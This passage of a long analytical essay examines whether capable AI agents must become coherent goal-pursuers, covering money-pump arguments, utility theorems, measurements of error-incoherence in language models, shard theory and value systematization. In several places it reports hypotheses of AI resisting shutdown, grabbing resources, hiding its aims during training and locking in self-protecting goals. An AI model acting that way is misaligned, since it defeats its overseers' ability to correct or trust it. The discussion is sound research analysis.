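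This can't be the whole explanation. Small error rates add up over the steps of a long proof, as they do over the columns of a long subtraction, so a model that finds long proofs must either make extremely few mathematical mistakes or be good at correcting them.

A defender of the core picture could reply that the lapses are mostly failures of perception. If the part of the model that processes images misses the steam above a mug, reasoning cannot recover it. This is a fair reply for the tasks that models nearly always fail, but it works less well for Humanity's First Exam, where the best models usually gave the right answer, so the information they needed must often have got through. A general core that could repair a long proof should also be able to notice an uncertain count and look again. The best models do this much less dependably with images than with mathematics, where their training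 can reward every answer that passes an automatic check.

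## Whether capable agents must become consistent

A model that counts the same coffee mugs correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next is inconsistent. Many people expect advanced AI to become fully consistent, which is usually called coherence. The term has at least three meanings in this debate, and an agent can be coherent in one sense but not in another.

Consistency can mean that an agent's preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. It can also mean devotion to one objective, which defines a pure goal-pursuer, or only that the agent repeats its errors, giving the same wrong answer to a question tomorrow as it does today. An agent can be consistent in one of these senses but not another. A stopped clock always shows the same time but has no objective. A poker program may have the single objective of winning money, yet it has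 to vary its play because opponents could exploit a predictable bluff. Someone who wants to write novels this year and breed horses next year may have orderly preferences on any given day without being devoted to one objective for long.

The main theoretical argument is meant to show that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles will pursue a single objective. The best-known measurements of language models, however, concern repeated errors.

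### Paying to go in circles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. She then accepts free switches to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves her with the slice she started with and one cent less. Philosophers call this kind of cycle a money pump. If she paid a cent for every switch, each cycle would cost her three cents.

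Inconsistency can waste money even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a hospital spends $900,000 on an operation that saves one life and turns down three treatments that would each save a life for $300,000. Spending the money on those treatments instead would save two more people. Yudkowsky uses a similar case to argue that an administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows must act as if every life had the same price, even if he would be horrified to name one.

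A subtler example involves chance. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. But if the choice is between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, most prefer the $5 million gamble. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox, and no utility function fits it. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the two choices require

U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m) and 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m)

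Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump as well. A switch is set to A, and someone is about to toss a coin. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A, or gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the player prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million, so she pays another cent to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her two cents on tails, or one cent on heads.

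### From money pumps to a forecast

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used money pumps to predict what advanced AI would be like. He argued that markets push people towards rational behaviour because other agents can profit from their irrationalities, and that competition between species does the same in evolution. But both correct only the weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and have a reason to remove them all. At the limit of this process, it would maximise expected utility.

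Omohundro thought the consequences could be serious even for a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also protect its utility function from changes and try to acquire resources such as computers and energy, which would help it win more games.

Yudkowsky makes a more cautious prediction. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much more capable than we are, we may not be able to spot its remaining mistakes, in which case it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. He also says that his examples are illustrations, not proofs, and refers readers to a large family of mathematical results.

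The full argument therefore rests on two premises, that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to throw away things they value, and that sufficiently advanced AI won't throw away things it values. Critics have attacked both premises, as well as the step from maximising expected utility to behaving like Omohundro's chess robot.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed.

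The first premise is true because nothing restricts what a utility function can be about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that for any history of behaviour, some utility function rates that exact history above every other. Even a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises a function that gives 1 to that series of twitches and 0 to anything else. The pizza customer might enjoy swapping slices and think the fun is worth a cent, in which case they haven't fallen for a money pump any more than a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back.

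Money pumps reveal a mistake only if we already know what the agent cares about. Trading in circles is wasteful for an agent that cares only about what it ends up with. But if an agent can care about whole histories, any sequence of trades could be the one it prefers, and we can't predict anything from the claim that it maximises expected utility. To argue from coherence that a chess robot would be dangerous, we need the further premise that the robot cares mainly about how the world turns out.

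Training could well make that premise true. When developers reward a program for winning games or passing tests, they penalise wasted moves, so training would soon remove a preference for going in circles. This is a plausible reason to expect agents that care about results, but it depends on how people train AI and what the training rewards, and doesn't follow from the mathematics of rational choice.

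### What the theorems say

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked the premise that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid throwing things away. He went through the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them says this. The most famous, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, says that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

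- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble on B, when both gambles have the same chance of giving some third thing instead. The Allais choices break this rule.
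- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Other results do, but they don't show that an agent needs consistent preferences to avoid it. Some show that an agent can avoid guaranteed losses from bets only if its degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument for expected utility, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

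An agent that always chooses when it has to can still have incomplete preferences, because it might choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. Someone might be unable to decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, for example. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single scale of utility can represent her preferences.

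There is a money pump for people like her. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. She can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album, which she likes no less than the egg.

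Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every money pump of this kind and never makes her act against her preferences. This holds if she knows which offers are coming, can think ahead and has transitive strict preferences, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The policy could fail only if every option at some later stage were worse than something she had already turned down, but she would have foreseen this and taken the better option at the start.

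The policy requires her to remember what she has turned down, which might be difficult for an AI that runs as thousands of copies without a shared memory. One copy could swap the egg and the dollar for the album while another swapped the album for the egg. Thornley's argument refutes the claim that mathematics rules out a capable agent keeping its preferential gaps, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent.

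The case for continuity is weaker still, because the known argument doesn't show that violating it leads to a certain loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, and the same cent to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This is odd, but each payment does reduce the risk. An AI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad would behave this way, and it might be hard to exploit.

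The other premise, that advanced AI won't throw away things it values, is more plausible. Developers work hard to make AI competent, and repeatedly paying for nothing is incompetent. But an agent can avoid the losses without repairing the preferences that cause them. The pizza customer only has to notice that she has seen this slice before and refuse the next swap. This would be another case of a heuristic with a check attached, and her behavior would look much like that of someone with consistent preferences.

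Repairing every inconsistency could also take a lot of computation. A thousand possible outcomes form 499,500 pairs, and a real agent faces far more than a thousand outcomes. Omohundro himself said that an AI would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. By the standard of bounded optimality, the best program for a given machine might leave many inconsistencies in place because repairing them would take computing time that is more useful elsewhere.

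### A pressure of unknown strength

These objections show that coherence isn't inevitable, but Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that it might still be likely. Although Shah showed that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, a pressure towards coherence can still make some behaviour much more probable.

Grace also thinks it matters what goes on inside the agent. If the twitching creature actually wants something other than to twitch and can notice the conflict, it has a reason to change, even though we could describe it as wanting to twitch. In one of Grace's examples, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave the same way, but we would expect the second couple to settle the argument eventually and drive off.

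Grace's more practical example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original membership offered, a waste of at least $52 a year. These choices are consistent with some utility function, but if the program is really trying to get its user a good membership and save money, it has a reason to fix its behaviour. If it doesn't, its developers have a reason to fix it, and customers have a reason to switch to a competitor.

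Grace expects repairs to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for a particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer works against itself. Similarly, a company that changes its strategy with each new chief executive will get less done than one that keeps to a single plan.

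This is a good reason to expect capable agents to become less wasteful, but a weaker reason to expect them to have a single objective. An agent that settles on a price for red balls can still care about other things, and it could trade off a hundred separate concerns at consistent rates. Those concerns would technically form one utility function, but the agent would be very different from a robot obsessed with chess.

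Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still make the Allais choices. The pressure may also barely apply to some systems, because AI Impacts notes that the arguments cover only things that have preferences. It isn't obvious that a language model has preferences in the relevant sense. If its choices come from many learned responses to different kinds of prompt, training could correct the conflicts that hurt performance one at a time and leave the rest alone.

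### Asking people who is a hot mess

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that, contrary to the usual forecast, more intelligent things behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the survey in detail. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous humans, and institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

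Eleven rankings by one researcher's acquaintances are weak evidence, and although the judges largely agreed about intelligence, they disagreed widely about coherence. To rate coherence, judges had to consider both how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company could score badly on the first because it pursues hundreds of aims, even if it does so efficiently. Intelligent behaviour is also harder to interpret. A crow may have as good a reason for everything it does as a sea anemone, but people will understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

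### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

The 2026 paper replaced opinions with measurements. It uses the bias–variance decomposition, but with a different source of variation. Gigerenzer and Brighton considered how a method's predictions would change if it learned from different data. Hägele and colleagues took a trained model and gave it the same question again and again, usually at least 30 times. They then calculated

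error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

where the totals cover all the questions in a set, and error is the sum of squared bias and variance. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence is 0. If its errors cancel out on average, its error-incoherence is 1.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 but are well behind today's models. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real software bugs and automatic tests check the result. The team also asked the models questions such as whether they would accept being switched off. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt.

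The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where the team could measure it. Models produce longer reasoning on harder questions, which explains part of the rise, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

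Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may write more because it is wavering between two answers. Or, as critics suggested, a question may allow only one or two answers with a short justification but many more with a long one, whichever model is answering. When the team instead had models think for longer by raising the limit in the developers' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The extra time may have let them correct mistakes.

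Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

### When a high score is good news

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why these figures are easy to misread. Take a single test that a model passes with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The model's average score is p and the target is 1, so

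squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

For a single pass/fail test, then, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that passes 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95, so a high value can just mean that the model usually succeeds.

With many tests, the formula becomes

error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ (1 − p)

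Error-incoherence is the average success rate, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. Equivalently, it is the chance that the model would succeed if we picked one of its failures at random and let it retry that test. Suppose two models each pass 90 per cent of attempts on a set of ten tests. One has a 90 per cent chance of passing every test, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The other always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0. Pooling failures across tests therefore helps distinguish scattered lapses from consistent failure on particular tests. But error-incoherence can never be higher than the average success rate, so a weak model can't score highly even if its failures are completely random.

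The SWE-bench results use this kind of error for each automatic test. For multiple-choice questions, the team mainly used a measure based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. The equation therefore doesn't hold exactly there, though other measures gave similar patterns.

The calculation suggests a less worrying explanation for the results on model size. If a small model never solves a hard problem and a larger one solves it half the time, error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5 because the larger model is better. On easy questions, a larger model may make fewer random errors, so the failures that remain are the ones it repeats. Some of these may come from mistakes in the answer key. A perfect model would get those questions "wrong" every time, and all its measured error would be bias.

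The same calculation can't explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy should, if anything, reduce error-incoherence. The finding about length is therefore more impressive than the findings about size.

### A toy optimiser and an average of many attempts

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They used a standard program to descend a bowl-shaped function from 20,000 starting points, in steps of fixed length. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step as a string of digits. In the test, the models generated all 2,048 steps of the descent themselves, so a small error in one step affected all the later ones.

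Larger models finished closer to the bottom. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The team concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

But the models in this test always chose the most probable next digit, so repeating a descent from the same place would give the same result. The variance came from the 4,096 different starting points. A model that always drifted left from one side of the bowl and right from the other would be predictable, yet much of its error would count as variance. The models also had only one objective to learn, and the training data demonstrated it at every step. The harder case is an AI whose training rewards fit several objectives equally well.

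The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence starts at 0.75. Averaging four attempts reduces variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence to 0.43. Averaging 32 reduces error-incoherence to about 0.09 and total error from 0.4 to 0.11.

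A model with time for more attempts can therefore average out its inconsistent errors, but not the errors it repeats. KataGo's blind spot for rings is mostly a repeated error, which is why extra search often failed to help. Many real actions, such as deleting a company's database, allow only one attempt, so an agent can't average over several tries.

For the same reason, we can't use error-incoherence to tell whether a model has a general core or a collection of heuristics. A faulty heuristic that always applies will produce the same error every time, while a general reasoner that occasionally slips will produce scattered ones.

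### The critics and the change of wording

*The Hot Mess of AI* suggested that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In one example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics thought the paper's experiments fell far short of supporting this suggestion.

Their main objection was to the word "incoherence", which the original paper and blog post used without qualification. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. The paper's measure describes only a model's failures and does not account for how rare they are. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model that fails at random once in a thousand attempts is almost completely incoherent. The second model would be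 far better at carrying out a long plan, including a harmful one.

Critics also disputed the summary of the results. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. And they objected to treating bias as a stand-in for wrong goals. A small model that repeatedly moves to the wrong part of the bowl is bad at the task, but this doesn't show that its goal is to get there. An AI that was hiding its real aims would give the right answers in tests like these, and its few genuine mistakes might be quite random.

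Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this criticism, agreeing that the word "incoherence" had confused people and that parts of the blog post had overstated what the results meant for much more capable AI. The revised post uses "error incoherence" throughout, and they now describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also stress that an AI might still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

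They kept their main claim. They replied that developers work hard to reduce the total error but don't try to control how much of it is bias and how much is variance, so a very capable model's remaining failures could be mostly either one. They also preferred to extrapolate from measurements rather than from thought experiments. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong outcome would also show up as bias, at least if it did so during the tests.

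That reply is reasonable within limits. If a model's unwanted behaviour varies at random between attempts, its copies are less likely to work together towards the same unwanted end. But the evidence comes mostly from questions with known answers, where the intended goal was clear and nothing rewarded the model for pursuing another. We can learn something from it about the mistakes models make when they are trying to do a task, and very little about what they would try to do if they had different goals.

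### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences instead of errors and found a clearer trend. They asked language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, then looked for cycles and tried to fit all of each model's choices with a single utility scale. More capable models had fewer cycles, and a single scale fitted their choices better. The more capable models' preferences between gambles also followed expected utility more closely.

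For comparison, a model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. A lower rate therefore needs an explanation. Grace's pressure, if real, is one possible explanation, but there are others. For example, a better model of human writing will also represent more consistently which outcomes people consider good, and it could rank them accordingly without wanting any of them.

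This is compatible with the hot-mess results. A model could rank a thousand outcomes without cycles and still make scattered mistakes when it tries to bring one about.

Critics replied that the question format may create some of the consistency the researchers found. A model that has to pick one of two options can't answer that it has no preference, and its choices can shift with the wording of the question or the order of the options. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels out a simple habit of picking the first option. But a model with that habit then appears exactly indifferent, though it may not have considered the outcomes at all.

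Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album suggests a sharper test. Suppose a model picks the egg over the album half the time, and still does so when $1,000 comes with the egg, but almost always prefers the egg with $1,000 to the egg alone. No single scale of value can fit these answers, because a model that valued the egg and the album equally should prefer the egg once the money is added. A good overall fit is therefore some evidence against large gaps of this kind, but a few could easily go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary comparisons. Researchers could look for them directly by gradually improving one option in pairs on which the model is evenly split. They would also need to check whether the model's survey answers match what it does when it acts as an agent and has something to lose.

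## Whether goals and values are heuristics too

If a programmer swaps the scores for winning and losing in a chess program that searches ahead, the program will use all the chess knowledge built into it to get itself checkmated. Its evaluation rules are reasoning heuristics that help it judge positions, while the scores are its motive and determine what it tries to bring about.

A reasoning heuristic can therefore be load-bearing even if the motive it serves is removable. Switching off Llama's subtraction neurons ruins its subtraction, whatever purpose the answer serves, but we can't infer from this whether a more capable model would still be honest. The removal test also works differently for motives, because changing a motive changes what counts as good performance. For example, the reversed chess program is terrible if we judge it by wins, even though it is excellent at its new goal of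 losing.

Skill and motive are harder to separate in a trained network. Someone who wanted AlphaGo Zero to lose could reverse its estimates of who is winning. But the network also suggests moves, and it learned to suggest winning ones, which would be little use for losing. Leela's preference for safe moves could be a mistaken rule about what wins games or something more like valuing safety for its own sake. The experiments fit both descriptions.

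### Values built up by reward

According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, human values are learned heuristics. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that are formed by past rewards and activated in certain contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations, and over time the person comes to value the friendship.

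Pope and Turner also use the example of a small child and a pouch of juice. The child starts with no interest in juice, but the taste of sugar triggers a reward. A simple model with invented numbers shows how several rewards could build a value. Suppose the child can see two relevant things, the pouch and the kitchen. Each has a strength, which starts at 0, and the child's urge to reach for the juice is the sum of the strengths of whatever is in view. Each reward then adds to both strengths:

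increase = ¼ × (1 − urge)

The first reward raises each strength to 0.25 and the urge to 0.5. The second raises the urge to 0.75. The third raises the urge to 0.875 and each strength to about 0.44.

Now suppose the child visits a grandmother. The pouch is in view but the kitchen isn't, so the urge to get juice is only 0.44. If the urge to lie down is 0.6, the child takes a nap, though an equally tired child at home would have gone for the juice. If the child drinks juice there, the reward strengthens only the pouch's effect on the urge, to about 0.58, and the value begins to carry over to new places.

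The child also learns that there is juice in the fridge. The juice shard can now favour a plan that has never led to a reward, such as crossing the room and opening the fridge. Other shards may favour different plans, and the child's choice depends on how strongly each shard is active. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, seem to choose between actions in roughly this way. Separate brain regions for hunting, fleeing and clinging to rocks send signals whose strength depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles.

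On this account, reward shapes what people want without necessarily being what they want. A woman who loves her family may refuse a drug she knows would be more rewarding, because she expects addiction to harm them. The juice shard likewise began as a rule that led to sugar, but the child now plans to get juice. If that is how values work, people may keep their values even after learning where they came from.

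### Genes and learned values

Shard theory is hard to test directly because a person's shards should depend on a long history of rewards that nobody recorded. Critics have instead attacked its assumption that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch.

The critics' main evidence is that many values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4, and researchers have also found some heritability in religious belief, moral judgement and taste in food. The heritability of some traits, notably intelligence, rises between infancy and adulthood. The critics argue that it should fall if genes provide only a few simple rewards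 at birth and people learn the rest from experience.

Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution presumably never selected for it. Genes might influence it indirectly, through how certain brain regions learn or how their neurons are first connected.

The same could be true of values. Suppose a second child's genes make sugar half as rewarding, so that rewards push the urge towards 0.5 instead of 1. After the same three drinks, that child's urge in the kitchen is 0.44 instead of 0.875. A twin study would find that a love of juice is heritable, even though both children learned it. Heritability that rises with age can also fit a learning theory, because people choose more of their own surroundings as they get older, and a small inherited difference in taste can then lead to very different experiences.

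Researchers also disagree about what genes can specify. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly make anyone afraid of death, because people learn the concept of death and it probably doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. Their critics reply that genes build spines without having to locate them first, because evolution keeps the variants that work. The comparison is imperfect, since a spine grows in the same place in everybody. But genes could make people afraid of something simpler, such as a sudden drop, and people could then learn how it relates to death. Pope and Turner accept that evolution guides learning with nudges of this kind, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many nudges there are and how specific they can be.

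The twin studies refute the idea that upbringing alone explains why people's values differ, but they are only weak evidence against the claim that values consist of many learned responses.

### One fixed goal in charge

Many forecasts about advanced AI assume a very different structure, in which an outermost process has a single permanent goal and decides which of the system's abilities to use. The abilities can't change the goal, however much the system learns. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this assumption and asked why people make it. Nostalgebraist later called a pure goal-pursuer organised this way a wrapper-mind.

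The wrapper contributes little skill. A goal of making paperclips doesn't help with choosing a chess move, so a paperclip-maker that plays chess well must be using some other ability. People have general abilities but no such wrapper, and their goals change. A child who loves spaceships at eight might love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, and people usually welcome such changes. A wrapper-mind would use its adult abilities to pursue whatever it had meant by "spaceships" at eight. Nostalgebraist asked why an advanced AI couldn't be more like a person, with moral doubts and some openness to persuasion. The coherence arguments don't answer this, because preferences can be coherent at any given time and still change later.

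Ruthenis replied with an argument about training. Suppose developers reward an AI for the profit it makes running shops. In an ordinary shop, it could do well with habits such as keeping the shelves full and answering customers quickly. But a habit that raises profit in one shop will eventually lower it in another. For example, keeping the shelves full is a mistake when the freezer has failed. Ruthenis argued that if training is varied enough, only an AI that explicitly aims at profit will do well everywhere. Training will also sometimes put the AI in shops close to bankruptcy, where any attention to other goals hurts its performance, so training will gradually remove those goals.

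Ruthenis conceded that habits are faster than explicit planning and often work as well. Ruthenis also accepted that shards are a real stage in an agent's development, and that development can stop partway, as it has in humans. Ruthenis therefore predicted that agents would move towards being wrapper-minds, but not that training would produce clean ones.

A commenter objected that Ruthenis had confused how an agent is organised with what it wants. An AI that wanted something other than profit, but understood its training, could pursue profit until training ended. It would score the same as a sincere profit-maximiser, so training could not favour one over the other. The commenter also thought the argument was close to circular, because Ruthenis could blame any exception on training that was not varied enough.

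Ruthenis then argued that a capable agent needs a heuristics generator, and that the generator has to aim at whatever training rewards. The commenter agreed that capable agents need to adapt, but thought that ordinary contextual rules could control when they adapt. One such rule would be "in a strange situation, look for a way back to a familiar one." This reply is plausible because a generator doesn't need a goal of its own. It can make rules for getting juice when the juice shard is active and rules for pleasing a parent when another shard is.

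Ruthenis's second step also depends on how much each extra motive hurts performance. Training removes a distracting goal with a force proportional to the distraction, as Ruthenis says, so a motive that distracts only slightly may survive for a very long time. If the shop AI likes to be polite and this lowers profit by a hundredth of a per cent, the effect could be lost in the random daily variation in sales. Training puts no direct pressure on a motive that only affects behaviour in situations that never come up in training.

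Another answer appears in the discussion under *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Even if an AI's goals drift at first, they may drift until the AI happens to acquire a stable goal, and stable goals are better at steering the future. Suppose one goal in a hundred would lead the AI to protect that goal from further change. After 100 changes, the chance that it has reached such a goal is

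1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

I find this more convincing than the argument from training, because it doesn't require anyone to reward a fixed goal. But it assumes that goals change more or less at random and that none of them favours staying open to change. Many people want to keep learning what is worth wanting, and an AI with that motive would have a reason not to lock in any other goal.

### Merging scattered values

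In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo proposes that an agent's many values could become a few if it came to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest example involving values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare.

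Ngo thinks such changes involve a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. Utilitarians give up a lot of conservatism for simplicity. Most people simplify their values less, and they hardly simplify some preferences at all. For example, few feel any need for a unified theory of which foods they like.

Ngo worries that an AI's reasonable-looking values could merge into dangerous ones. For example, an AI that values emotional connection with people and wants to appear trustworthy might merge the two into a goal of gaining influence over people. But merging could also produce good values. Obedience and ordinary morality might merge into a goal of doing what a person would have wanted on reflection.

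Ngo suggests "grokking values" as a short description of the process. The comparison with the clock network is helpful partly because it is imperfect. When that network replaced its memorised sums with a formula, researchers could check the formula against the correct answers to new sums. Values have no such set of correct answers. Several principles may fit an agent's past choices equally well but imply opposite choices in a new case.

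Ruthenis questioned why an agent would let a new principle displace its old values. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might want a better economy, but only as a means of helping them. Ngo replied that most values are too vague to leave alone. Many people approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but disapprove of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. They also think it makes no moral difference whether someone acts by lever or by hand. Resolving this conflict means working out what the rule against killing covers, which may change the rule.

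But resolving conflicts needn't reduce the number of principles. Another commenter compared moral judgement to skill at chess, using the chess master Josh Waitzkin's account of how he learned. Beginners learn a fixed value for each piece. Stronger players learn that a queen often works better with a knight than with a bishop, and later learn the exceptions. Their rules multiply and depend more on context, and much of this knowledge is too automatic to put into words. Moral experience might work the same way.

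There may also be no separate value to merge. The blogger tsvibt argues in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that a human value isn't a single concept, plan or piece of brain tissue. For example, when someone meets an old friend after many years, any warmth they feel may fade quickly because the old habits of being together have gone. In humans, then, a value seems to depend on much of the rest of the mind. Tsvibt allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate.

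Ngo himself doubts that merging would go to extremes. AI systems have more storage and data than brains do, so they may need simplicity less. For an AI that already has a concept of human flourishing, promoting it may be almost as simple a goal as filling the universe with some tiny molecular pattern, and much closer to the AI's earlier values. Values can also become narrower. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its further training.

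### A promise that nobody would check

Suppose Nora has always kept her promises by habit, and then becomes able to calculate the effects of each one quickly and accurately. She has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, but gets an invitation that is worth 10 units more to her than helping would be. Breaking the promise would cost the neighbour 4. There is also a 10 per cent chance that word gets around and costs her 30, an average cost of 3. The overall gain from breaking the promise is therefore

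10 − 4 − 3 = 3

Even if Nora's habit of keeping promises was only a shortcut to good results, replacing it with calculation might not lead her to accept the invitation. Promises are useful because other people can rely on them. If the neighbour knew that Nora would recalculate on Saturday morning, he would book a removal firm just in case. A good calculator might therefore keep her promises as a general policy, so the fact that Nora turns up doesn't show that she values promises for themselves.

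A secret promise is a better test. Nora promised a dying man that she would visit his grave every year. Nobody else knows, and she has worked out that the visits benefit no one. If she still goes, she may value keeping her word. Or she may be going out of a habit that her calculations haven't yet changed, like someone with a new job who drives to the old office. Her reaction when she notices what she is doing should help distinguish the two. The driver will turn round, but if Nora values her promises, she will put next year's visit in her calendar. She would also refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about promises.

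According to shard theory, Nora's new ability mainly helps her plan how to act on a value she already had. She may have formed the habit of keeping promises because it earned her praise and trust, but she can now want to keep them even when it will earn her neither. Her loyalty should also vary with context. She may be scrupulous about a promise to a dying friend but careless about one she made by ticking a box on a website.

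If Nora were a wrapper-mind whose goal was total welfare, she would stop visiting the grave once she was sure it helped nobody. She would still keep promises when that was the best policy, or when the calculation wasn't worth the effort. If her fixed goal were instead to keep her word, she would visit the grave whatever else she had to give up. So even on the wrapper account, we can't conclude that calculation would remove the habit unless we know the goal.

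On Ngo's account, Nora might ask why promises matter. If she decides they matter because people rely on them, she can stop visiting the grave. If she decides they are part of honesty, she will keep visiting and may become stricter about other things, such as white lies. Both principles fit almost everything she did before, so an observer could not have predicted which she would adopt.

Someone who gets better at calculating no longer needs a shortcut, but that alone doesn't remove a motive. Before Nora could calculate, a shortcut and a motive may have produced the same behaviour. Similarly, if an AI keeps its promises throughout training, its developers can't tell from that record alone whether it would still keep them once it could work out when breaking them would benefit it.

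### Motives inherited from human text

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that language models acquire a wide range of human-like motives, or personas, in pretraining. He says later training is thought to select one or more of these personas more than it gives the model a completely new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone.

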